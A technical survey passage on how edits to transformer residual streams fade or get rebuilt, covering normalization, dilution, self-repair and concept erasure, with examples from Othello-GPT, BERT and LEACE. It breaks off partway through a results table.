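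The edit $(0,10,0)$ is ten times as long as $(0,1,0)$ but changes the second coordinate of the copy only 7.1 times as much. It also lowers the first coordinate, which the edit didn't touch, by 29%, because the edit lengthens the stream and the normalizer then divides every coordinate by a larger number. The Jacobian doesn't capture this drop because it is accurate only for small edits. In general, if an edit is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, every other feature in the copy shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The loss is about 2% at $r = 0.2$, 29% at $r = 1$ and 68% at $r = 3$. A strong edit therefore weakens the other information the sublayer needs, which limits how far one can compensate for dilution by making the edit longer.

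In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Wan2.1-1.3B, a pre-norm model that generates video. Video diffusion transformers typically have one coordinate with massive activations. The researchers changed that coordinate at tokens in the first frame and near the edges of later frames, then measured what the next block wrote at those tokens. Setting the coordinate to 2.5 times its largest value anywhere in the video cut the attention writes to 0.50 times their normal size and the MLP writes to 0.52 times. Setting it to zero raised the writes to 1.3–1.5 times normal. At the unedited tokens, the MLP writes barely changed and the attention writes changed by about 10% at most. This makes sense because a normalizer acts on each position separately, and only attention carries the effect to other positions.

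### The copy and the stream

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer normalizes only its own copy of the residual stream, so the reductions in an edit's size do not compound across sublayers. Suppose the stream is $(10,0,0)$ and the edit adds $(0,1,0)$. The next sublayer reads 0.172 in the second coordinate. If it then writes $(30,0,0)$, the stream becomes $(40,1,0)$, with the edit still at its full size of 1. The following sublayer reads 0.043 in the second coordinate because the stream is now longer, and the earlier normalization does not affect this value.

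An edit along the stream's direction also persists. A sublayer produces the same output whether it reads $(11,0,0)$ or $(10,0,0)$. But if that output is $(0,10,0)$, the edited stream becomes $(11,10,0)$ and the unedited one becomes $(10,10,0)$. These point in different directions, so the next sublayer can respond to the edit.

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, makes the general point with derivatives. A small change to a pre-norm stream passes through each sublayer as $I + J_k$, where $J_k$ is the combined Jacobian of the normalizer and the sublayer. Multiplying these factors over many sublayers gives

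$$\prod_k (I + J_k) = I + \sum_k J_k + \dots$$

where the dots stand for products of two or more $J_k$. The $I$ carries the edit to the end of the stream intact, without passing through any of the sublayers' normalizers. As Emadi notes, this does not guarantee that the edit survives, since the other terms may cancel part of it. The products do pass through several normalizers: they describe how an edit changes one write, which changes a later write, and so on.

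Only the final normalizer acts on the stream's direct path to the output. It divides the stream by $\|h_L\|$, its length after the last layer, regardless of which layer was edited. Apart from any learned offset, this scales every token's score by the same factor, so it can change the model's confidence but not which token ranks first. The ranking depends on whether the edit outweighs the rest of the stream in the scores, which becomes harder as the stream grows.

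### Why norm growth weakens later responses

A small edit $\delta$ to the residual stream $h_k$ changes sublayer $k$'s output by roughly $(\sqrt d/\|h_k\|)(I - \hat h_k\hat h_k^\top)\,\delta$ multiplied by the sublayer's Jacobian with respect to its normalized input. If that Jacobian stays the same, doubling the norm of $h_k$ halves the change in output.

Later blocks respond less to a fixed edit as the residual stream grows because they normalize their input. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied networks made of feedforward blocks, mostly before training. Many of them used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without normalization, a ReLU block without offsets doubles its output when its input doubles, so its response to a small fixed change doesn't depend on the stream's norm. With a normalizer at the input, the response at layer $\ell$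 falls as $1/\sqrt\ell$, because the stream's norm in an untrained network grows as $\sqrt\ell$. Everett also found that the stream grew and the response fell with depth in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, both before and after training.

Larger weights in later layers can offset some of this. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that a pre-norm block's sensitivity to its input grows in proportion to its activations. In GPT2-XL, attention weights grow about as fast as attention outputs, so a fixed edit might change late attention outputs by about the same absolute amount as early ones. The change would still be a smaller fraction of the late outputs, because they are larger.

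### Normalizing the stream or the writes

In a post-norm model, where $h_{k+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_k + F_k(h_k))$, each sublayer multiplies a small change by $J_{\mathrm{Norm}}(I + J_F)$. The change cannot bypass the normalizer, so the normalizer's effects accumulate across sublayers. If an edit only lengthens $h_k + F_k(h_k)$ without changing its direction, the normalizer removes the edit permanently.

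Suppose the stream starts at length 1, each write has length 0.5 and is at right angles to the stream, and the edit doesn't change any of the writes. In a pre-norm model, the stream's length after 24 writes is $\sqrt{1 + 24 \times 0.25} \approx 2.65$, so an early edit keeps 38% of its original share of the stream. In a post-norm model, the normalizer returns the stream to length 1 after each write, which shrinks the edit by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25}$ each time and leaves 7% of it after 24 writes. This difference depends on pre-norm writes staying the same size. If they grow in proportion to the stream, an early edit's share shrinks by a constant factor per write in a pre-norm model too.

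In untrained networks, Everett measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a small change at the input can still alter the output. It collapsed with depth in post-norm networks and levelled off in pre-norm ones. The post-norm collapse happened because each layer's contribution stayed large relative to the stream. The bracket in the Jacobian, which removes a direction from the stream at every layer, had little effect. When Everett replaced the post-norm normalizer with a version that gave the same output but had a Jacobian without the bracket, the collapse was almost identical, differing by at most 0.4% of full rank. These results come from feedforward networks without attention, so they may not carry over to trained transformers.

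Some models, such as Google's Gemma 2, also normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. This leaves an edit in the stream untouched, as in an ordinary pre-norm model, but it changes how the sublayers can respond. With a fixed gain, the normalized output always has roughly the same length, so an edit can change its direction but not its length by much. If the raw output is very short, normalization scales it up and amplifies any difference the edit made to it. The stream still grows in such models. In Everett's untrained networks of 384 blocks, the stream's typical coordinate grew from 1 to about 19.7 with output normalization and 14.5 with pre-norm.

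### What happens when an edit shortens the stream

An edit that shortens the stream, as projecting out a concept always does, strengthens every other feature in the normalized copy. If the stream is $(10,4,0)$ and an edit removes the 4, the length falls from 10.8 to 10, so the first coordinate of the copy rises by 7.7%.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing at the output of real models. They studied self-repair, in which the loss of one component changes the output less than expected because something later offsets it (recomputation is one possible cause). They replaced a single attention head's output with that head's output on unrelated text, then ran the rest of the model. They also calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct next token's score, or logit, without passing through any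 later sublayer. If replacing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, instead of the expected 0.5 or so, the self-repair is about 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repairing. But they also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. These models run the attention and MLP of each layer side by side, so only the final normalizer comes after a last-layer head. For that case they derived

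$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalizer's scaling factors before and after the replacement, each proportional to the stream's length, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the stream shortens so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Scaling up the existing logit adds 0.2 and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

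They measured the ratio for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on a million tokens, keeping the 2% where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens, rising to 98.75% when they replaced the head's output with its average and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. They tentatively suggest that the head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and unrelated output rarely makes up the lost length. Selecting these tokens makes this more likely, because where a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably do too.

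It is uncertain how much of all self-repair this explains. Rushing and Nanda suggest possibly 30%, but they measured the normalizer's contribution as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Without that limit, the averages were too extreme to interpret. They describe the result as a sign that the effect exists, not a precise estimate.

The final normalizer only scales up whatever is left, so this kind of repair doesn't restore what the head contributed. It also applies mainly to edits that remove something. Adding a steering vector usually increases the stream's norm, so the normalizer weakens the other features.

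Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to what they call erasure neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

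### Changing the stream's direction or its length

If normalization discards length, rotating the residual stream should affect the model more than stretching it by an equal distance. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model that uses LayerNorm. They either rotated the stream in a random direction while preserving its length, or lengthened or shortened it along its original direction. Both changes moved the stream by the same Euclidean distance, 5 in the main comparison, for streams with a typical length of 15 to 25.

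By the final layer, the difference caused by rotation had grown from 5 to 123.8, a factor of 24.8, while the difference caused by rescaling had grown from 5 to 38.9, a factor of 7.8. Rotation also raised the model's loss 5.4 times as much as rescaling did, and 42.9 times as much at a distance of 1.

The growth figures reflect repeated edits, though, because the researchers made the change at every layer from 8 to 15 and at every token position. Eight changes of size 5 in unrelated directions would add up to about 14 with no amplification. The measured differences at layer 15 were 35.9 for rotation and 12.7 for rescaling, so repeated changes could account for nearly all of the rescaling figure but less than half of the rotation figure. After layer 15, where the edits stopped, the two differences grew by almost the same factor, 3.4 for rotation and 3.1 for rescaling.

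Rescaling keeps having an effect because, once a sublayer adds its output, the rescaled stream points in a slightly different direction than it would have without rescaling. That difference can then affect later sublayers like any other change of direction, which could explain why the two rates converge.

Rescaling did more damage than rotation on a test where the model had to choose the grammatical verb form in sentences such as "The dogs run". Without any change, the model was right 89.5% of the time. At a distance of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation lowered it by 1.6. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the stream's length encodes how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure, but they found only a weak correlation (0.14).

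Vardhan and Teja used only five random seeds, and random rotations may behave differently from edits aimed at a concept. The pattern in the loss also appeared in the larger Pythia-1.4B and in OPT-1.3B, another model with LayerNorm. It reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, where rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalization is probably the reason. But RMSNorm and LayerNorm both remove a pure change of length, so their formulas alone don't explain the reversal.

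## How later layers can rebuild a concept after an edit

An early edit can keep its full size in the residual stream and still have little effect, because later layers add the original concept back. Suppose the prompt is "The film was dreadful. Overall, I thought it was", and a researcher edits the last position at layer 5 so that a probe detects positive sentiment there. At layer 12, an attention head copies negative sentiment from "dreadful" to the last position, which moves the probe's reading back towards its old value.

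An edit changes a concept's value from $c$ to $c'$. A later sublayer recomputes the concept if its write moves the reading from $c'$ towards $c$ and depends on information about $c$ that the edit left unchanged. The second condition rules out a sublayer that adds the same amount to the reading on every input. One can test this condition by changing the remaining information too. If the prompt had "delightful" instead of "dreadful", a head that recomputes sentiment would write positive sentiment.

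### What the residual stream still carries

In a standard transformer, the tokens enter only once, through their embeddings. A later layer, such as layer 12, has no direct access to the prompt, so it can recompute a concept only from information still in the residual stream.

In principle, the residual stream carries all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that if a model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, the probability that two different prompts lead to the same hidden state at the last token is zero. They found no such collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states at a single layer, working from left to right and trying candidate tokens at each position until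 one reproduced the state.

The theorem is about unedited states, and it doesn't show that later layers can use all this information. The recovery method runs the model again on each candidate token, which a later layer can't do. Still, the result makes it unlikely that an early layer has discarded the information a later layer would need to recompute a concept.

Some newer designs give later layers direct access to the tokens. *TIDE* (2026) describes a transformer in which every layer can look up the identity of the token at its position, so even a complete edit of the residual stream would leave that information available to later layers.

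### Unedited positions and the cut

The original concept can survive an edit at other token positions, from which attention can bring it back. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain when this is possible. They split a network into two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with an intermediate representation $Z$ between them:

$$X \xrightarrow{f_1} Z \xrightarrow{f_2} Y$$

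$Z$ must be a cut, meaning that the output $Y$ depends on the input $X$ only through $Z$. In a transformer, the residual streams at all positions together form a cut after any given layer. The stream at one position usually doesn't, because later attention sublayers can use the others. After the last layer, no attention remains, so the stream at the final position is enough to predict the next token.

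If a researcher replaced the residual streams at every position in layer 5 with those from another prompt of the same length, the model would produce the same output as it does for the other prompt, because later layers would have no information from the first. So if the original concept returns after an edit, the edit must have left some trace of it somewhere in the streams at the edited layer.

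In the film example, the researcher edited only the last position. Language models usually let each position read only itself and earlier ones, so the edit can't change the stream at "dreadful" in any layer. The head at layer 12 reads the same content there with or without the edit. Its output might still differ, because the edited position helps determine where the head attends.

Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why, in a model trained on the board game Othello, editing the last position at several layers worked better than editing it at one. They suggest that many layers of a transformer add to a representation in the residual stream and read from it. If so, an edit at layer 5 may change only an early version of the concept, which later layers then revise.

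The original concept can also return when the model generates text. In the early layers, each new token attends to the prompt's residual streams as they were before the edit, so the concept can reach the new token's position unless the researcher edits that position too.

### Other encodings in the same vector

Editing every position isn't enough if the edit changes only one of several encodings of the concept. In the two-neuron "animal or vehicle" example, the probe reads one copy and later layers read the other, so the later layers bypass the edit without rebuilding anything. It would be recomputation if a later sublayer read the second copy and wrote its content over the first, which would also restore the probe's original reading.

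Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for such redundancy in BERT, an older language model, in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They split each 768-coordinate hidden state at the fourth layer into halves and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the original model, the first half held 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the whole vector would have held 4.8 nats, so most of what one half contained was also in the other. These figures are estimates of lower bounds, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

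To reach every copy, they used the same kind of probe as in the image classifier, a dropout probe, which trains with random parts of its input hidden. They turned this masking off during the edit so that the edit changed all the copies the probe had learned.

They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where one grammatical structure calls for "was" and another for "were". Edits made with ordinary probes of word depth had little or no effect on BERT's choice. Masking 40% of the probes' input during training made the effects much larger. These edits also affected a version of BERT trained to answer questions, although an earlier study had found no sign that it used grammatical structure. The masking made the probes slightly worse at predicting structure, so better predictions don't explain the larger effects.

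Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested redundancy by deleting a probe's direction and training a new probe on what was left. The experiments used small sequence models, some of them transformers, on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Jiang then kept deleting directions until either no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions were gone. The hidden states had 128 coordinates, and in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model, at least some runs reached the 100-deletion limit before probes fell to chance.

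One encoding spread over many correlated coordinates could take many deletions to remove, so a hundred directions may not be a hundred separate copies. But the models did depend on the information in these directions. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

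Even the larger deletion may not remove the whole concept. In one run, 23 deletions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the model still solved the task, presumably by using an encoding that linear probes can't detect.

### More than one sufficient cause

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time and shatter it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock is a cause. Similarly, a researcher who edits one of two sufficient encodings of a concept may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

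Suppose instead that Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. A network does something similar if a backup component affects the output only when the main component is missing.

Mueller notes that researchers had found backups in large language models but not true overdetermination. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes the output. The change can be tiny, though, if the response levels off. For example, a neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms might each be enough to activate a third neuron that predicts country names, so once one is active, the other adds little.

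### Repeated writing and correction

When later layers recompute a concept, the difference between the edited and unedited runs may remain or disappear. Suppose an edit changes a concept reading from +4 to −4, and five later layers each write +2 along the concept's direction, using information at other positions. The table compares the result if those writes stay the same with the result if the third layer responds to the edit by writing +10 instead of +2.

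| After later layer | Unedited reading | Edited, same writes | Edited, third layer responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +10 | +2 | +10 |
| 4 | +12 | +4 | +12 |
| 5 | +14 | +6 | +14 |

In repeated writing, the layers write the same amounts with or without the edit, so $\tilde w_j - w_j$ is zero for all five writes in the difference identity. The edited reading ends at +6 and the unedited reading at +14, so the whole difference of −8 is still there. A probe that reports only the sign would miss this difference and make it look as if the network had restored the concept.

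The output may look restored too. If later layers turned the reading into a probability through a logistic function, a reading of +6 would give 99.75% and +14 would give more than 99.99%, so few tests of the model's behaviour would distinguish the two readings.

If the third layer writes +10 instead of +2, the difference itself disappears, and every later reading along this direction is the same as without the edit. This correction requires the third layer's write to depend on the edit, either directly or through something the edit changed earlier.

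Repeated writing is much like dilution along the concept's own direction. The difference stays at 8 while the unedited reading grows from 4 to 14, so the difference falls from twice the unedited reading to 57% of it. Unlike ordinary dilution, repeated writing can also change the sign of the reading.

As with dilution, the timing of a fixed-size edit doesn't affect the final reading. Adding −8 gives +6 whether the edit comes before or after the five writes. But a researcher who uses a probe to set the reading to −4 will add −8 if editing before the writes and −18 if editing after them, so the late edit works better because it is larger.

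Correction can make timing matter even when the size is fixed. Suppose each later layer writes its usual +2 plus $\gamma$ times the current difference between the two runs. After $n$ layers, the difference is

$$-8\,(1+\gamma)^n$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is repeated writing. With $\gamma = -0.2$, only −2.6 of the original −8 remains after five layers, and an early edit loses more because it passes through more layers. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the later layers amplify the edit and the difference grows to −12.9.

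### Self-repair and erasure

Researchers have mostly studied correction by removing components and measuring self-repair, but finding no self-repair doesn't rule out recomputation. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the total effect on the output minus the direct effect, where the direct effect excludes any response from later components. Suppose the output is the final concept reading. With repeated writing, both effects are −8, so self-repair is zero even though later layers recomputed the concept five times. With correction, the direct effect is still −8 but the total effect is zero, so self-repair is 8.

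Self-repair can also happen without recomputation, for instance when the final normalizer scales up what is left, or when a later component erases less than usual. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show the difference between erasure and replacement in a toy model:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Here $u$ is the value in the input, $x$ is what an early component writes (normally $u$), and $f$ is what a later component adds. The table uses $u = 4$ and includes repeated writing for comparison.

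| Later component | $f(x,u)$ | Output when $x=4$ | Output after removing $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if $x=u$, otherwise $u$ | 4 | 4 |
| Repeated writing | $2.5u$ | 14 | 10 |

Erasure and self-repair both hide the removal completely, but only self-repair keeps the input's value in the output, because it recomputes that value after the edit. Erasure cancels whatever the early component wrote, so it needs no information about $u$ and leaves no value along the concept's direction.

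McGrath and colleagues found two responses when they replaced an attention layer's output in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. Another attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. That figure includes the reduced erasure by MLPs, and the researchers didn't establish what information the compensating attention layers used, so it isn't an estimate of recomputation. The result may not carry over to early edits, because removing early layers had almost no direct effect on the score but a large total effect, which means later layers did not compensate for the loss.

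The function $f = u - x$ would do the same job as the self-repair function in the table, without needing a component that detects damage and switches on. It writes nothing when $x = u$ and otherwise replaces $x$ with $u$, whatever the edit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for this simpler kind of response. Four language models judged factual statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these core neurons by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much later components supported the verdict. For most of them, a straight line fitted well:

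$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the core signal. The intercept doesn't depend on that signal and partly reflects information about the statement that reaches the component by other routes. One component can therefore combine repeated writing with correction.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the core signal on. A counterweight already opposes the core signal in the unedited model, so when an edit weakens the signal, its opposition weakens too. A component that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend in the line. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate values of $\lambda$ held out of the fit, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

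This could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found, where self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Replacing a component's output with one from unrelated text changes its signal by a different amount each time. But Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components linked to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. All the core neurons were also at layer 18 or later, so how later layers respond to an early edit remains open.

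### Edits to directions the model doesn't use

Sometimes an edit has no effect because the model never used the edited direction. Li and colleagues describe a hidden state with two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, in which $Z_1$ contains the concept but later layers read only $Z_2$. An edit to $Z_1$ could do nothing even if it stayed at full size and no later layer restored the old value. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls such directions causally inert, and dead weight when a probe relies on them heavily.

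Even a probe that uses relevant information may give a poor direction for editing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the direction that best separates two classes generally isn't the direction in which their averages differ. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus noise, $y + n$, and another only the noise, $n$. A good probe subtracts the second from the first to recover $y$, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. The smallest edit that changes the probe's reading from −1 to +1 is also $(1,-1)$, but the class averages differ by $(2,0)$. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate would therefore receive half the intended change.

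Tucker, Eisape and colleagues may have tested models that ignored grammar on their task, which would have left later layers nothing to rebuild after an edit. They trained versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used ordinary and dropout probes to edit the models' representation of grammatical structure. The models always answered that the second sentence followed, whatever the grammatical structure, and no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Redundant copies of the grammatical information could still have escaped the probes.

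## Experiments in which an edited concept returns

If later layers recompute a concept, probes placed after an edit should show the old value returning. Researchers have seen this in models ranging from a small network that plays a board game to an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Most of the experiments can't establish whether later layers write the same thing with or without the edit (repeated writing) or change their writes in response to it (correction).

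### Flipped discs in Othello-GPT

In one of the earliest reports, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs they enclose to their own colour. The model has 8 layers and a residual stream with 512 coordinates. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a sequence of squares, without giving it the board or the rules. Even so, only 0.01% of its top predictions for the next move were illegal.

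To test whether the model represents the state of the board, researchers trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, so the researchers used small neural networks instead. The error rate of these probes fell from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7.

They then used the probes to flip one disc at a time in the stream. They edited only the last position, where the model predicts the next move, by repeating the step

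$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the hidden state $x$, $B'$ is the board with the disc flipped, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each edit, the researchers ran the next layer and edited its output in the same way, repeating this through the last layer.

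The test used 1,000 natural boards, which can occur in legal play, and 1,000 unnatural boards, which can't. For a flipped board with $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it included. With edits from layer 4 onward, the model averaged 0.12 errors on natural boards and 0.06 on unnatural ones. Without any edit, it averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same flipped boards. The result for unnatural boards is especially informative because the model can't have learned the right moves for them from its training games.

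In one example, the researchers turned the disc on square C4 black at layer 5. By layer 6, before the next edit, the probe read the disc's original colour again. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc stayed black.

Li and colleagues had expected a one-layer edit to fail, because later layers at the last position can still read board information from earlier positions, which the edit doesn't change. For instance, the residual stream one position back may still encode the unedited board as it was one move earlier. A later layer could combine that with the latest move to recompute the colour of C4.

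This example doesn't show whether the later layers are correcting the edit or writing what they would have written without it. Suppose a positive reading means white, the edit sets C4's reading to −3, and each later layer adds 4 whether or not the stream was edited. Layer 6 brings the reading to +1, so the disc looks white again. Each new edit to −3 would fail in the same way, but the disc eventually stayed black. The later layers may add less about C4 even without edits, the later edits may have pushed the reading further below zero, or the earlier edits may have changed what the layers wrote. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the layers' writes with and without the edits.

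Editing more layers didn't always help. Starting before layer 4 made the results worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the poor board representations in the first few layers. An edit there can fail simply because the probe gives a bad direction, without any later layer restoring the old value. Starting too late also failed, even though the edit changed the probe's reading, because too few layers remained to work out new legal moves. (An appendix names layer 5 as the best starting point instead, with 0.22 errors on natural boards.)

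### How many layers an Othello edit needs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a simpler edit for the same model. Earlier linear probes had done badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. To flip a disc, the researchers added the probe's direction for the desired value to the residual stream at every layer. The edited model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.723 without an edit.

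They also varied which layers they edited, and the predictions changed only when they edited enough of them. They suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. Information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it, which could happen without any layer changing what it writes. Or the model may repair itself after an edit, which would be correction if later layers counteract the edit.

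The total size of the edit may matter too. The probe directions are similar from layer to layer, so if the scaling factor stays the same, adding a vector at all eight layers is roughly like adding one vector eight times as long. Comparing the eight-layer edit with a single edit of the same total length could test this.

Later layers could find the original colour through another direction Nanda and colleagues studied, which encodes whether the latest move flipped a disc. When they subtracted this "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour, the model mostly predicted moves as if the disc hadn't flipped. Scored against the board with that disc unflipped, its average errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The model therefore uses the flipped direction, and editing only a disc's colour leaves this evidence of the original colour in the stream.

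### Part of speech in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether later layers recover removed information. They used a 12-layer version of BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The main concept was a word's part of speech, in 12 coarse categories such as noun, verb and determiner.

Their removal method, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats on what is left until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common category. At BERT's last layer, this removed 264 of the stream's 768 dimensions. For the recovery test, they removed part of speech from one layer at every position except BERT's special marker tokens, then ran the remaining layers normally and trained new probes on each.

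When the word was not masked in BERT's input, later layers recovered most of the information. After removal at any of the first seven layers, the new probes were 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than usual. Removal at higher layers reduced their accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

When the researchers replaced the word with a mask, the trend reversed, and later layers recovered much less part-of-speech information after early removal than after late removal. After removal at layer 2, the new probes were 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common category, so the later layers had recovered very little.

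The contrast suggests that later layers recompute the part of speech from the visible word. Knowing that the word is "the" is enough to classify it as a determiner, and a linear method that removes part of speech can leave plenty of information about which word it is. A later layer can use that information to recover the part of speech. At a masked position, the starting embedding contains no information about the missing word, so the model has to infer its part of speech from the context. If early layers do most of this inference and later layers don't repeat it, removing the result early would do lasting damage.

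Norm growth can't explain the recovery, because BERT is a post-norm model and its residual stream doesn't keep growing. Even if it did, dilution couldn't restore the removed information.

However, INLP removes only linear information, so part of speech may have survived in a form that linear probes can't read. Later layers could then have recomputed the linear form from what survived, rather than from the word's identity. The researchers also trained new probes at each layer, so the information may have returned in different directions from the ones they removed.

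The number of remaining layers also matters. Five layers can rebuild the concept after removal at layer 7, but only one can after removal at layer 11. This difference alone could make late removal look more damaging when the word is visible. It can't explain the masked results, where early removals did the most lasting damage even though they left the most layers for recovery.

Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing results for visible and masked words too closely, because they didn't control for differences such as the number of dimensions removed. Results for other concepts were also less consistent. For named entities such as people and places, early removal was harder to recover from when the word was masked, as with part of speech. For the beginnings of phrases, late removal was harder to recover from whether or not the word was masked.

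The test doesn't separate repeated writing from correction, because the new probes would find part of speech again in either case.

The effects on BERT's word predictions broadly match the recovery results. Removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word was masked, and at layer 11 when it was visible. In the layer 11 case, it lowered accuracy by 40.99 points more than removing random directions did. But the model can predict a visible word mostly by copying it, so good predictions of visible words after an early removal are only weak evidence that the model rebuilt the part of speech.

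### Removing fewer dimensions

INLP may also remove a lot of useful information besides the concept. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a more precise method, based on a proof that linear classifiers can't detect a concept if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every category. To remove the concept, one therefore only has to remove the differences between these averages:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

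Here $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Among the linear edits that hide the concept from every linear classifier, this one changes the hidden states least on average.

With 18 part-of-speech categories, there are at most 17 independent differences between the averages, so LEACE removes 17 dimensions. In the same experiment, INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of BERT's residual stream, and classifiers could still detect part of speech better than chance afterward.

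With the words visible, removing part of speech from a single layer of BERT with LEACE had only a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8, and the largest effect at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The researchers doubt that the loss of part of speech explains the INLP result, since INLP removed so much other information. That extra removal may also explain some of the accuracy that Elazar and colleagues' later probes lost.

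The mild effect of early removal is consistent with later layers rebuilding part of speech, but it would also occur if BERT didn't need the concept in those layers. The reanalysis measured word predictions and didn't train new probes on later layers, so it can't show whether the concept returned. It also can't distinguish repeated writing from correction.

A second experiment in *LEACE* removed part of speech from the input to every layer, so that no layer could pass it on in linear form. The researchers fitted the edits one layer at a time, because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers produce. They used LLaMA and Pythia models and measured prediction error in bits per byte.

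| Model | No removal | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
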